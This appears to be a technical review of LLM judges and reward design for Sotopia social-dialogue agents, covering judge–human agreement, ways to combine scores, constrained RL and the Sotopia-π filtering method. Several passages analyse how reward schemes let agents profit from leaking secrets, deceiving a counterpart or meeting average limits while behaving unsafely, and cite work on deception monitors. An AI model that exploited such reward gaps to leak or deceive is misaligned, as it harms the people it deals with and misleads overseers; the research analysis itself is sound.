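Judging models can also rank conversations similarly but score them differently. Yu and colleagues scored a behaviour-cloned agent on Sotopia-hard with five judges. Its average for goal completion was 6.06 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.19 with Qwen2.5-72B. Scores from papers that used different judges are therefore hard to compare, even if the judges rank agents in the same order.

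### Newer judges on social dialogue

Recent work has replaced the GPT-4 of 2023 with much stronger judging models, and their results depend heavily on the question.

*Sentipolis* comes closest to repeating the original test. Fu and colleagues simulated a small town of 25 agents and scored the conversations on six criteria, two of which, believability and social rules, come from Sotopia. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Pooled agreement between people and judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.825. The highest agreement among the people themselves was 0.871. The pooled figure may overstate agreement if it combines criteria with different ranges, since people and judges can easily agree that believability usually scores higher than social rules. Fu and colleagues consider the agreement on social rules uninformative because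 violations were close to zero. This problem remains from 2023, and a better judge can't solve it when the conversations contain so few violations.

*SocialGym* (2026) checks a judging model against the results of games instead of human ratings. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, gave the seven Sotopia scores to every player in 4,588 episodes. In the competitive games, the player with the higher reward also had the higher overall score in 92.5% of 15,501 pairs, counting a tie as half. Part of this agreement arises because the judge could read the outcome in the transcript. With the goal score removed, agreement was still 81.0%. Winners may have behaved more believably or gained more materially, but the judge may also have scored them higher because they had won.

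Judges agree less with people on vague qualities. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) tested judges on 50 samples that people had annotated. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with people at only 0.34 on intentionality and 0.35 on style, even after extensive work on the prompt. Its correlation was above 0.5 on whether a reply had the same meaning as the original and included the necessary information. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools during a conversation, agreement was also higher on whether the task succeeded (kappa 0.68) than on the quality of the dialogue (weighted kappa 0.53). The judge in Sotopia likewise does best on goal completion, which often has a visible answer.

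For *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent $132,400 recruiting and training human annotators because they didn't trust models to judge social intelligence. The annotators compared two models' replies to the same scene, and model judges fell well short of people on this task.

*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), which tests models that hold spoken conversations, is a good counterexample. Five experts and two model judges answered the same questions about 140 participants with yes, partly or no. Claude Opus 5 matched the experts' majority answer 89.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 85.0%, while the experts agreed with each other 77 to 88% of the time. Agreement was probably high partly because three possible answers under shared rules are easier to agree on than an eleven-step scale.

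Averaging scores also raises agreement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares people's ratings of 300 pieces of model behaviour with those of a group of judging models. On single pieces, the correlation was 0.14 for deference and 0.60 for guardedness. Agreement was substantially higher for each model's average scores, reaching 0.78 for guardedness. The sample was chosen to cover a wide range of scores, which also raises agreement, for the reason shown in the leak example.

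Comparisons of Sotopia agents average scores over many episodes, so random judging errors largely cancel, though averaging doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too lenient. Training uses the score of a single episode or utterance, so the random errors remain.

### Newer judges on leaks, rules and deception

Recent judges are good at detecting leaks when they know exactly what must stay private. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a study of privacy in AI agents, the judge agreed with people on 92.0% of 50 tasks (kappa 0.83) and 95.5% of 157 protected pieces of information (kappa 0.887). The paper attributes this agreement to explicit privacy contracts and to requiring the judge to refer to the leaked content. *MuPPET* (2026), which studies conversations with several participants, reports kappas between 0.87 and 0.92 on 103 samples.

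These figures are far better than the 0.22 from 2023, but the studies differ in more than the models they used. A kappa of 0.83 with 92% agreement means that leaks and non-leaks were both common in the sample, whereas leaks are rare in Sotopia. The judge in *AgentCIScope* also had a list of protected information, while Sotopia's judge must first work out what a character wants to hide.

Judging models still have difficulty with partial leaks of private information. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), the judge matched a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations, under a strict rule that only a complete and explicit disclosure counts as a leak. In all seven disagreements, the assistant had given away part of the secret or a strong hint, which the reviewer correctly passed and the judge sometimes flagged. In *CI-Work* (2026), which studies agents that handle company information, the judge mostly made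 the opposite error. It matched the human consensus in 88% of cases, and in 38 of the 43 mismatches it missed a use of sensitive information that people had seen. *CI-Work* therefore treats its leak rates as a lower bound.

Sotopia has cases like these too, such as the phone seller who comes close to stating the target price. The rule in *PrivacyBench* would not count this as a leak, while Sotopia's question would let a judge deduct almost any number of points. A newer judge might score such cases very consistently and still disagree with people, or people might disagree with each other.

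There is much less evidence on social rules. *LoSoNA* (2026) tests whether agents adapt to a group's norms. Its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the exact norm, with examples of messages that follow it and break it, and decides only whether a new message complies. Sotopia's judge has to decide which norms apply, whether the character broke one and how serious the violation was. Sotopia's broad question still produces few deductions with recent models. In *SocialGym*, the social-rules score is 0 almost everywhere because deceiving an opponent within a game does not count as a violation. That is reasonable for a game of bluffing, but a judge that applied the same logic to a sale would not deduct points from the seller who invented a rival.

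Judges that look for deception directly agree with people fairly well. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required its judges to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 with the human consensus, with people rejecting no more than 15% of their lie labels. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 met both requirements on both sets of test items. GPT-5.1 reached a kappa of 0.815 over 60 items, and people rejected 9.3% of its lie labels. The human annotators saw the relevant facts as well as the dialogue, which makes a lie much easier to identify.

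In *Lies We Can See* (2026), which studies deception by agents that also use gestures and movement, two people reached a kappa of 0.792 with each other and 0.709 with the judge, Qwen3.6-27B. In *Confidently Deceptive*, the monitor caught 89% of the responses that most people considered deceptive, and people agreed with 94% of the responses it flagged. These percentages exclude responses that people marked as unclear, where a judge would most need checking.

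Measuring how far a listener is misled may match human judgement better than counting lies. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares several measures of deception with human ratings of 60 dialogues from four tasks. In the tasks where deception was more common, ratings closely followed belief misalignment, which is how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. One lie that the listener believes can raise this score more than three that the listener ignores. Sotopia's judge could apply the measure to price limits by estimating what each character believes the other's limit is.

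## Combining several scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning maximizes a single reward, so training has to combine the judge's seven scores into one. This means deciding how much goal success makes up for a leaked secret, a choice that is necessary even if the judge's scores are always correct.

### The price of a secret

Sotopia's overall score is a weighted sum in which every score has the same weight, one seventh. Adding up the lower ends of the seven scales gives its lowest possible value, and adding up the upper ends gives its highest. In the order goal, believability, knowledge, secret, relationship, social rules and financial benefits:

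lowest = (0 + 0 + 0 − 10 − 5 − 10 − 5) / 7 = −30/7

highest = (10 + 10 + 10 + 0 + 5 + 0 + 5) / 7 = 40/7

Equal weights also mean that one point gained on the goal cancels one point lost on secrets. An agent that reveals its most critical secret (−10), and so turns complete failure on its goal into complete success (+10), gets the same total reward as if it had kept the secret and failed. If revealing the secret also improves the relationship by a point, the total is higher.

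Two hypothetical agents play Donovan, who leaked classified information and wants Noah to watch a comedy. One argues for the comedy and fails to persuade Noah. The other confides that he leaked the information, may go to prison and badly needs a laugh, and Noah gives in.

| Score | Keeps the secret | Confides the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 3 | 9 |
| Believability | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 2 |
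| Secret | 0 | −7 |
| Relationship | 1 | 3 |
| Social rules | 0 | 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0 | 0 |
| Overall score | 15/7 ≈ 2.1 | 16/7 ≈ 2.3 |

The agent that confides has the higher average, despite losing 7 of the 10 points available for secrecy. A designer could prevent this by giving secrecy more weight. Confiding gains 8 points on the other dimensions and loses 7 on secrecy, so the order reverses if secrecy has more than 8/7 the weight of each other dimension. But the weight needed depends on the leak, and if Donovan had won Noah over with a hint that lost only 2 points, it would have to exceed 4. If the judge noticed only one leak in four, the average loss would shrink to a quarter, and both thresholds would be four times as high.

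Without the norm scores, a plain average of goal completion, relationship and knowledge (the three scores in Sotopia-RL's reward) gives the discreet agent 2.0 and the agent that confides 4.7. This reward protects Donovan's secret no better than the goal score alone, and its relationship score adds a second incentive to confide. A reward with several dimensions protects norms only if it includes the norm scores and gives them enough weight.

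### Weight on paper and weight in practice

A dimension's weight affects how agents rank only where their scores on that dimension differ. If every agent scores 0 for secrecy, the ranking is the same whether secrecy counts for a seventh of the reward or for most of it.

The averages that Zhou and colleagues report for four models come close to this case. GPT-4 did best overall, with seven scores that add up to 23.17, and MPT-30b-chat, a small open model, did worst, with 13.08. Goal completion accounts for 3.52 points of the 10.09-point gap and believability for 3.11. The two norm scores have two sevenths of the weight, but together they account for −0.05 points of the gap.

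Believability mattered in that comparison because MPT-30b-chat often failed to stay in character. Believability scores vary little among more capable agents. Across the ten agents that Yu and colleagues compare on Sotopia-hard, average believability ranges only from 8.81 to 9.01, while average goal completion ranges from 5.61 to 7.81.

A score's influence on the reward is roughly its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. Suppose 3% of characters lose 5 points on secrecy for a leak and the rest lose none. The average is then −0.15, close to GPT-4's −0.14, and the standard deviation is about 0.85. If goal completion has a standard deviation of 2.5, it has about three times the influence of secrecy at the same weight. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training models to turn written music into programs, describes the same problem in GRPO. When the rewards are summed first, those that vary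 most can dominate what the model learns, even if others have substantial weights.

Labeling single utterances makes the signal even rarer. Yu and colleagues scale each label by the episode's score, so an episode with a secret score of 0 gives every utterance a secret label of 0. If 3% of episodes contain a leak, and each leak comes from one of the character's ten utterances, only 0.3% of the labels differ from 0. At that rate, about 95% of GRPO's groups of 16 replies would contain no leak, and the secret score would cancel out in those groups.

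### Rescaling a score that is almost always 0

Designers often convert all scores to a range from 0 to 1 before adding them, so that no score dominates because its scale is longer. *ALSO* does this using the fixed minimum and maximum of each scale. In Sotopia the conversion leaves the relative weights unchanged, because all seven scales are exactly 10 points wide. Each score is shifted by a constant and divided by 10, so the average becomes (sum + 30)/70. A secret score of 0 turns into 1, but losing a point for a leak still lowers the reward as much as gaining a goal point raises it, and the agent that confides in Noah still gets the higher reward.

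Yu and colleagues instead use the lowest and highest labels that occur in the data:

rescaled label = (label − lowest label) / (highest label − lowest label)

This rescaling can drastically change how much each score counts relative to the others. If 997 of 1,000 secret labels are 0 and the lowest is −2, the −2 becomes 0 and the zeros become 1, so a two-point leak lowers the reward as much as a drop in goal score from 10 to 0. Adding a single label of −10 changes the rescaled value of −2 to 0.8, which cuts the penalty for the same leak to a fifth. If nobody leaked anything, the lowest and highest labels are equal and the formula divides zero by zero.

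Rescaling also can't create variation that the labels lack. In the example, 997 of the 1,000 labels are still identical. A reward model that always predicts 1 for secrecy has an average squared error of at most 0.003, so it can achieve a low error without learning to recognize a leak.

Rescaling believability scores can magnify small differences that may be mostly noise. When Yu and colleagues added believability to their reward as a fourth score with equal weight, goal completion on Sotopia-hard fell from 7.81 to 6.30, below the behaviour-cloned model's 6.76. They suggest that believability has little to do with reaching the goal and distracts the reward model. Magnifying small differences may also have contributed, but they did not test this separately.

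GRPO rescales a second time when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this can give different summed rewards the same advantage. If two replies can each earn two rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. The reply that earned both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that earned a single reward. GDPO avoids this by normalising the rewards separately within the group before weighting and adding them. It outperformed GRPO on software tool use, mathematics and programming.

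Normalising each score separately has a much larger effect when leaks are rare. If one of 16 replies leaks a secret, its secrecy advantage is −3.75 and each other reply's is 0.25. This makes the norm score count, but the −3.75 is the same whether the judge deducted 1 point or 10, and even if the judge flagged a leak by mistake. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a related effect in agents that earned a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. Because normalisation cancelled the coefficient on that reward, even a tiny signal produced advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9.

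When one reply is better at keeping a secret and another is better at reaching the goal, GDPO still leaves the choice between them to the reward weights. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three replies earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and write that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages. This is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights each reply's total advantage is zero, as it is under GRPO.

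### Setting a floor instead of a price

The table below compares the alternatives to a weighted sum on the same four invented agents, with a 5-point penalty for every leak. The last column counts the goal score only in conversations without a leak, assuming that goal scores are equally high with and without one.

| Agent | Goal | Conversations with a leak | Secret | Goal + secret | Goal, if no leak |
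|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 8.0 | 40% | −2.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Guarded | 6.8 | 20% | −1.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Discreet | 6.0 | 2% | −0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Silent | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Open has the highest reward under equal weights. The designer can instead set a limit on leaking and maximise goal completion within it. If the average secret score must be at least −1, Open is excluded and Guarded is the best of the four.

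The usual way to train under a constraint is to add the norm score to the reward with a weight λ that changes during training, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

reward = goal + λ × (secret − floor)

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for adjusting it. After each stretch of training,

new λ = max(0, λ − η × (average secret score − floor))

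where η is a step size. With a floor of −1 and a step size of 1, an agent averaging −2 raises λ by 1. An agent averaging −0.1 lowers it by 0.9, though never below 0. The multiplier is a price for leaking that rises while the agent leaks too much and falls when it leaks less than the limit allows.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied this method to GPT-2, training it to continue everyday dialogues using two rewards, one for resembling the reference reply and one for matching its intent. As either reward rose, a separate measure of quality first rose and then fell. They therefore constrained each reward to stay near the point where raising it stopped improving quality, using multipliers in place of hand-picked weights. The quality measure combined other automatic metrics, not human ratings. Their thresholds keep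 scores from going too high, but the same mathematics can keep a norm score from falling too low.

No fixed weights make Guarded win under a weighted sum, although it is the best of the four agents for a designer who accepts an average of −1. Guarded beats Open only if secrecy has more than 1.2 times the weight of the goal, and it beats Discreet only if secrecy has less than about 0.9 times that weight.

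Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a stronger result using a simple patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and otherwise as much as possible in the corridor between them. From the corridor it can enter either room, and from a room it can stay or return. The best policy is to toss a coin at every step, which divides the time equally among the three places. But for any fixed weights, some policy that always makes the same choice in each place earns at least as much reward as tossing the coin. The agent can therefore ignore one room entirely without losing any reward.

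A changing multiplier doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can keep moving around the value at which two policies tie. In the table, Open and Discreet tie when secrecy has about 1.05 times the weight of the goal. Slightly below that, training favours Open, which leaks too much and raises λ until training favours Discreet, which lowers λ again. Averaged over training, a suitable mixture of the two meets the floor with a goal score of about 6.9. But when training stops, the agent is either Open, which leaks in 40% of conversations, or Discreet, which scores two points lower on the goal.

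Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) show this in *ReLOAD* with a simulated figure that had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. In a single training run, the figure switched between walking normally and lying on the ground, but averages over several runs made training look stable. Their method extrapolates from the latest change in the gradient, which damps the swings, and they prove that in an idealised setting the final policy then converges too.

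The problem is probably milder for language models. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which discourages all-or-nothing policies and lets fixed weights on the scores produce mixtures of behaviour. The penalty may also make the swings smaller, but a designer would still need to check the saved model's norm scores, because an average over training can hide the swings.

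### Averages that hide individual leaks

A floor on the average score doesn't limit how low the score can go in any single conversation. Guarded meets a floor of −1 while leaking a secret in every fifth conversation. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts with harm scores of −10 and 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes although half its answers are unsafe. In an experiment, they started from a model that met the average limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but penalising every unsafe response did.

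Sotopia's norm scores make compensation harder because their maximum is 0, so good behaviour in one conversation can't build up credit for another. If the floor is set at exactly 0, a single leak in any conversation violates the constraint. But no agent can then score above the floor, so λ can never fall, and every leak or false alarm from the judge raises it permanently. The guarantee that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove assumes that some policy exceeds the floor by a margin, which is impossible here.

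To keep safe answers from earning credit, Peng and colleagues count only the unsafe part of each cost, max(cost, 0). Sotopia's norm scores already work this way, so they can be added to the reward with a suitable weight.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to enforce such limits. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the limit on the average and adds a fixed penalty for exceeding it, arguing that enforcing the limit on every response leads to "brittle" optimisation of the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximises helpfulness under a limit on average harm, does not guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. It proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. For Sotopia, the case for a limit on averages is fairly strong as long as the judge is poor at identifying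 individual leaks. But a model can appear to meet any of these limits if the judge consistently overlooks its leaks.

### Putting secrets strictly first

A strict priority ordering compares agents on secrecy first and uses goal completion only to break ties, so no amount of goal success can make up for a leak. Among the four agents, it selects Silent, which has a perfect secret score and achieves nothing. A very large weight on secrecy also selects Silent. Once secrecy counts more than 60 times as much as the goal, Discreet loses more reward from its rare leaks than it gains from its goal score.

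*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving some instructions strict priority, but acknowledges that a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing somebody. Similarly, an agent that puts keeping a secret above everything else might refuse to speak, because speaking always carries some risk of revealing it.

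*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) limits strict orderings to objectives that nobody would trade against each other, and notes that these may be uncommon in practice. Profile secrets don't obviously qualify, since people confide in friends to gain their trust. A hidden price limit is an even weaker candidate, because a seller sometimes has to reveal something about it to reach a deal.

A strict ordering is also hard to train. *SPA* (2025), which puts harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, describes the exact procedure as infeasible for fine-tuning language models. It approximates the ordering with pairs of responses in which the preferred one does at least as well on both measures. Such pairs can't teach a model what to do when leaking a secret would win the argument, because then neither reply is better on both.

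### Vetoes and gates

A veto rejects any conversation or reply that breaks a rule, however well it does otherwise. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends such hard or nearly hard limits for privacy, legality and non-deception where the context requires them. The system first removes the actions that violate an active limit and then picks the most useful of the rest.

Wang, Li and colleagues already use a veto when training Sotopia agents, but for format rather than norms. A reply that departs from the required format gets a reward of −2. Any other reply gets a goal reward multiplied by a length factor, both between 0 and 1, so a badly formatted reply always scores lower than a well-formatted one. A similar rule could give −2 to any reply that reveals a secret.

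A gate is a gentler version that counts one reward only if another reaches a threshold. Liu and colleagues tested this on math problems where they wanted correct answers first and short answers second. Since brevity was easier to achieve, giving correctness a larger weight did not reliably make it the priority. Counting the brevity reward only when the answer was correct worked better.

A reward for Sotopia could count the goal score only when the secret score is 0. The last column of the table shows this rule, where Discreet gets the highest reward and Silent gets none. This is the only rule in the table that rejects both the agent that leaks most and the one that says nothing, without requiring a choice of weight or tolerable level of leaking.

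But a gate sets the reward to 0 whether the agent hints at a secret or reveals all of it, so an agent that has let something slip has no incentive to withhold the rest. An agent that expects to fail anyway also loses nothing by leaking, because its reward is 0 either way.

A veto of −2 removes that second weakness but again gives the agent a reason to stay silent. Suppose an agent's average reward is 0.5 in conversations without a veto and 0 if it says nothing. If the judge vetoes more than one conversation in five, silence gives a higher average reward. Some vetoes may be false alarms, which the agent can do little to avoid except by talking less.

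Vetoes can also weaken the goal signal within a GRPO group. Suppose 15 replies have rewards around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a sixteenth gets −2. The group's standard deviation rises to about 0.66, so normalization shrinks the differences between the 15 acceptable replies to less than a third of what they would otherwise be. The agent learns to avoid the leak but learns little from that group about persuading Noah.

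## Training on conversations selected by the goal score: Sotopia-π

Sotopia-π, the method that Wang, Yu and colleagues published in 2024, uses only the goal score, and only to choose which conversations an agent should copy. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how the seven scores relate to one another, as a weighted sum, a floor or a veto would require. Newer methods have overtaken it, though some of them still train on its tasks.

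### Writing new tasks

Wang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write new scenarios for training, because training on the 90 test scenarios would have made the test invalid. They drew 510 short prompts, 170 from each of three datasets on everyday social behaviour and norms, and asked GPT-4 to turn each one into a scenario with a private goal for each character. Some attempts failed, probably because the prompt was too vague, leaving 462 tasks.

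The prompt "Travel without food" led to a scenario in which two friends on a road trip have packed no food and the next restaurant is hours away. One has to persuade the other to drive on and make do with foraging or a few snacks, while the other has to persuade the first to turn back or find the nearest town.

Nobody checked these tasks by hand, and some contain mistakes. In another task, two friends have fallen out because one wrongly accused the other of sharing private information. GPT-4 told the accuser, Agent1, to apologise. It told the accused, Agent2, to understand Agent2's feelings and give them space, so it had evidently mixed up the two characters. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that a large number of imperfect tasks worked well enough, but left open whether careful selection would work better.

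### Collecting and rating conversations

Each round produced ten conversations on each of 100 tasks, with a different pair of characters every time. In behaviour cloning, GPT-4 played both characters. In self-reinforcement, the agent being trained played both and then learned from its own best conversations. The full method first applies behaviour cloning to Mistral-7B, then uses the resulting model to produce the conversations for a round of self-reinforcement.

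Self-reinforcement needs no teacher, so it is useful when a better model is unavailable or the agent has already caught up with it. Wang, Yu and colleagues ruled out GPT-3.5 as a teacher because Mistral-7B surpassed it after one round of copying GPT-4.

GPT-4 then read the conversations and gave each character a goal score. It had also written the scenarios and generated the example conversations, and it selected the best ones for training. GPT-4 later scored the trained model's test conversations as well. The only other model in the test was GPT-3.5, which played the partner.

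### Ten conversations through the filter

For behaviour cloning, the filter keeps some data from every task, then adds any other data that scores high enough. The example below uses the road trip task and invented scores, but it follows the rule that Wang, Yu and colleagues describe.

| Conversation | Goal score, friend who wants to drive on | Goal score, friend who wants food | Whose lines the filter keeps |
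|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | Drive on |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | Food |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | Nobody's |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | Drive on |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | Both |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Food |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | Drive on |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | Food |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | Nobody's |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | Nobody's |

The two conversations with the highest goal scores for each character automatically go into the training set. These are conversations 4 and 5 for the friend who wants to drive on, and 5 and 6 for the friend who wants food.

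The filter then goes down the two rankings together, pairing one character's third-best score with the other's third-best, and so on. Each score has to beat the lower of that character's average on this task and the average over all tasks. If the average over all tasks is 7.5, the thresholds here are the task averages, 5.9 for driving on and 5.1 for food. If either score in a pair fails, the filter drops both.

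The third-best scores, 8 and 8, pass, and so do the fourth-best, 8 and 7. The fifth-best scores are 7 and 5. The 7 is well above its threshold, but the 5 is 0.1 below its own, so the filter discards both. The sixth pair, 6 and 4, fails for the same reason, and every lower pair fails too. The filter has kept eight of the twenty sets of lines, four for each character.

Taking the lower of the two averages makes the filter lenient. On a hard task, a conversation only has to beat that task's average. On an easy task, where the average might be 9, a score of 8 still passes because it beats the average over all tasks.

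The training data includes the winner's lines from conversation 4, even though the friend who wanted food got only 2 points. It includes nothing from conversation 3, in which both friends got a fair part of what they wanted. The filter selects lines by how well each character met their own goal, so it doesn't favour agreements that suit both sides.

Self-reinforcement uses a simpler rule, keeping the top 20% of conversations on each task by goal score. Applied to each character separately, this keeps only the automatic choices in the example, the lines from conversations 4, 5 and 6. A round of 100 tasks then yields at most 4,000 training utterances, since no conversation runs beyond 20 turns. According to the project page, 20% worked best.

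Wang, Yu and colleagues had first tried a fixed cut-off, raising it over several rounds. It needed careful tuning, brought little improvement and worked badly across tasks of different difficulty. With a cut-off of 7, for example, a sale in which the buyer's and seller's price limits don't overlap might contribute almost none of its ten conversations, while a chat between friends who want the same thing would contribute all ten.

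A fixed share has the opposite weakness, because it keeps two conversations out of ten even when all ten are bad. It also can't separate skill from luck. Someone who wants to drive on may get 9 points for arguing well or because the other friend gave in at once, and their lines go into the training data either way.

### From kept conversations to a new policy

Every kept line becomes one example to imitate, and the other character's lines appear only as context, unless the filter has kept them too.

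Wang, Yu and colleagues trained with QLoRA, a method that compresses and freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional weights. This let them train on four GPUs. They went through the data 20 times for behaviour cloning and 5 times for self-reinforcement.

### Why only the goal score

Wang, Yu and colleagues chose the goal score because GPT-4's ratings had agreed best with people's on that dimension in the validation by Zhou and colleagues. A practical reason, which they don't give, is that ranking only works if the scores differ. Nearly every secret score is 0, so ranking ten conversations by secrecy would usually leave all ten tied, and the top two would be picked at random.

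But a filter that ignores secrecy will sometimes select leaks. In the earlier invented example, Donovan gets 3 for his goal when he keeps his secret and 9 when he confesses his crime to Noah. The filter would very likely keep the conversation with the confession and discard the other. The agent would then learn the confession word for word as an example of how to persuade a friend to watch a comedy.

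### What the judge's scores showed

The test covered all 90 scenarios with two pairs of characters each, and the 14 hard scenarios with ten pairs each. Wang, Yu and colleagues also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, to check whether social training had caused the model to lose knowledge. They did not report MMLU scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Agent | Goal, all scenarios | Overall, all scenarios | Goal, hard scenarios | Overall, hard scenarios | MMLU (% correct) |
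|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 5.07 | 2.33 | 3.84 | 1.98 | 49.2 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 5.83 | 2.57 | 4.12 | 2.11 | 43.5 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 7.27 | 3.41 | 5.25 | 2.76 | 47.5 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 7.62 | 3.44 | 5.34 | 2.76 | 48.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 | 2.93 | 4.39 | 2.29 | – |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 3.31 | 5.92 | 2.79 | – |

Most of the improvement came from behaviour cloning, in which the model learned by imitating GPT-4's conversations. This alone raised the goal score on all scenarios by 2.20 points, and self-reinforcement added another 0.35. With both, a seven-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4's goal score when GPT-4 was the judge, but human raters gave it lower scores.

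In the paper's headline result for the hard scenarios, the trained agent nearly matched GPT-4, scoring 5.71 against 5.89. Those scores come from the 28 conversations that people also rated. On the full 140 conversations, the scores were 5.34 and 5.92, a gap about three times as large. Self-reinforcement added 0.89 points to the cloned model's goal score in the small sample but only 0.09 in the large one. The larger sample is more reliable, and it gives little reason to think that self-reinforcement helped on hard tasks.

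The overall score rose by 1.11 points on all scenarios, and about a third of that came from goal completion. Believability, relationship and knowledge contributed almost a fifth each, although they were not used to filter the conversations. GPT-4's conversations were better than Mistral's in most respects, and an agent that copies whole conversations learns their other strengths as well as how to persuade. The fully trained agent has a higher overall score than its teacher, mostly because it scored better on knowledge (4.43 against 3.73).

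On MMLU, the fully trained agent lost less than a point, and Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that social skill and the ability to answer questions may be independent of each other. But self-reinforcement alone lowered the score by almost six points. Part of that loss may come from the format of the answers. When a model didn't answer in the expected form, the evaluation counted the first option it mentioned, or a random option if it mentioned none. A model trained on dialogue could lose points this way without losing any knowledge.

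### A filter never penalises anything

Both filtering and reinforcement learning change the probability of utterances, and the difference lies in the weight w that each utterance gets:

change to the policy = sum over utterances of w × (the change that makes the utterance more probable)

In Sotopia-π, w is 1 for a line that the filter keeps and 0 for one that it discards. In GRPO, w is the advantage, which can be negative. The four replies in the earlier GRPO example had advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so training would make the two weaker ones less likely. A filter that kept only the best reply would give the four replies weights of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

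Training on the filtered conversations makes the weaker replies slightly less probable, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the best reply has become more probable. But every alternative becomes less probable, whether it is good or bad. An insult in one discarded conversation has no more effect on training than a polite remark in another.

The same holds inside a kept conversation, where every line by the selected character gets a weight of 1. If the friend who wants to drive on opens conversation 4 by mocking the other's appetite but goes on to win the argument, the mockery gets the same weight as the line that won it. Wang, Yu and colleagues did not score utterances individually, so a poor line can stay in the training data if its conversation is kept.

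The problem is worse when the agent has a consistent bad habit. If it opens all ten conversations on a task with an insult, the two best conversations also open with one, and the agent trains on them. GRPO also fails to correct a habit that every reply in a group shares, because the penalty cancels out. But it doesn't reinforce the insult on net, because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence of how much the missing penalty matters. They collected conversations in which a cloned Llama model had scored below 7 on its goal, had GPT-4o find the turn that went wrong, and sampled five new continuations from there. If the best continuation improved on the original, they paired the two. They then trained the model in different ways and had each version talk to a copy of itself.

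Training only on the improved conversations did not raise the goal score, which was 7.81 for the cloned model that training started from and 7.76 afterwards. When training also made the matching parts of the failed conversations less probable, the score rose to 8.56. With GPT-4o as the partner, the scores were 7.53 before this training, 7.65 after training on the improved conversations only, and 8.13 after training on both the improved and failed ones.

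The best method also trains only on selected stretches of a conversation, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. Two other methods contrasted whole good conversations with whole bad ones, and both reached about 8.3 in self-play. Those two methods used different good conversations, but all of the evidence suggests that an agent that already converses well learns more from seeing its mistakes next to a better alternative than from more good examples.

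### What has overtaken it

Wang, Yu and colleagues suggested online reinforcement learning as a next step, if researchers could avoid the cost of having a large model rate every reply. Other researchers took this up within a year or so. *SAVOIR* (2026), which presents a method for dividing credit among utterances, describes a series of work that starts with Sotopia-π and continues with SDPO, Sotopia-RL and the adaptive reasoning method of Wang, Li and colleagues.

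Yu and colleagues repeated the Sotopia-π recipe on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge and the cloned model as the partner. On Sotopia-hard, self-reinforcement raised the goal score only from 6.76 to 6.84, while their own method reached 7.81. On all scenarios, self-reinforcement lowered the goal score from 7.80 to 7.36 and the overall score from 3.55 to 3.36.

One possible explanation is that self-reinforcement works best on a weak model. Mistral-7B was erratic before training, so its best two conversations out of ten were probably much better than its usual ones. A model that already converses well produces ten conversations of similar quality, and the top two may rank highest because of an accommodating partner or a generous judge. In that case, the agent learns very little from training on them, and some of that may be noise.

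Later work has reused the Sotopia-π tasks more than the goal-score filter. Ma and colleagues trained on 410 of the tasks, and Yu and colleagues list the Sotopia-π data among the datasets they used.

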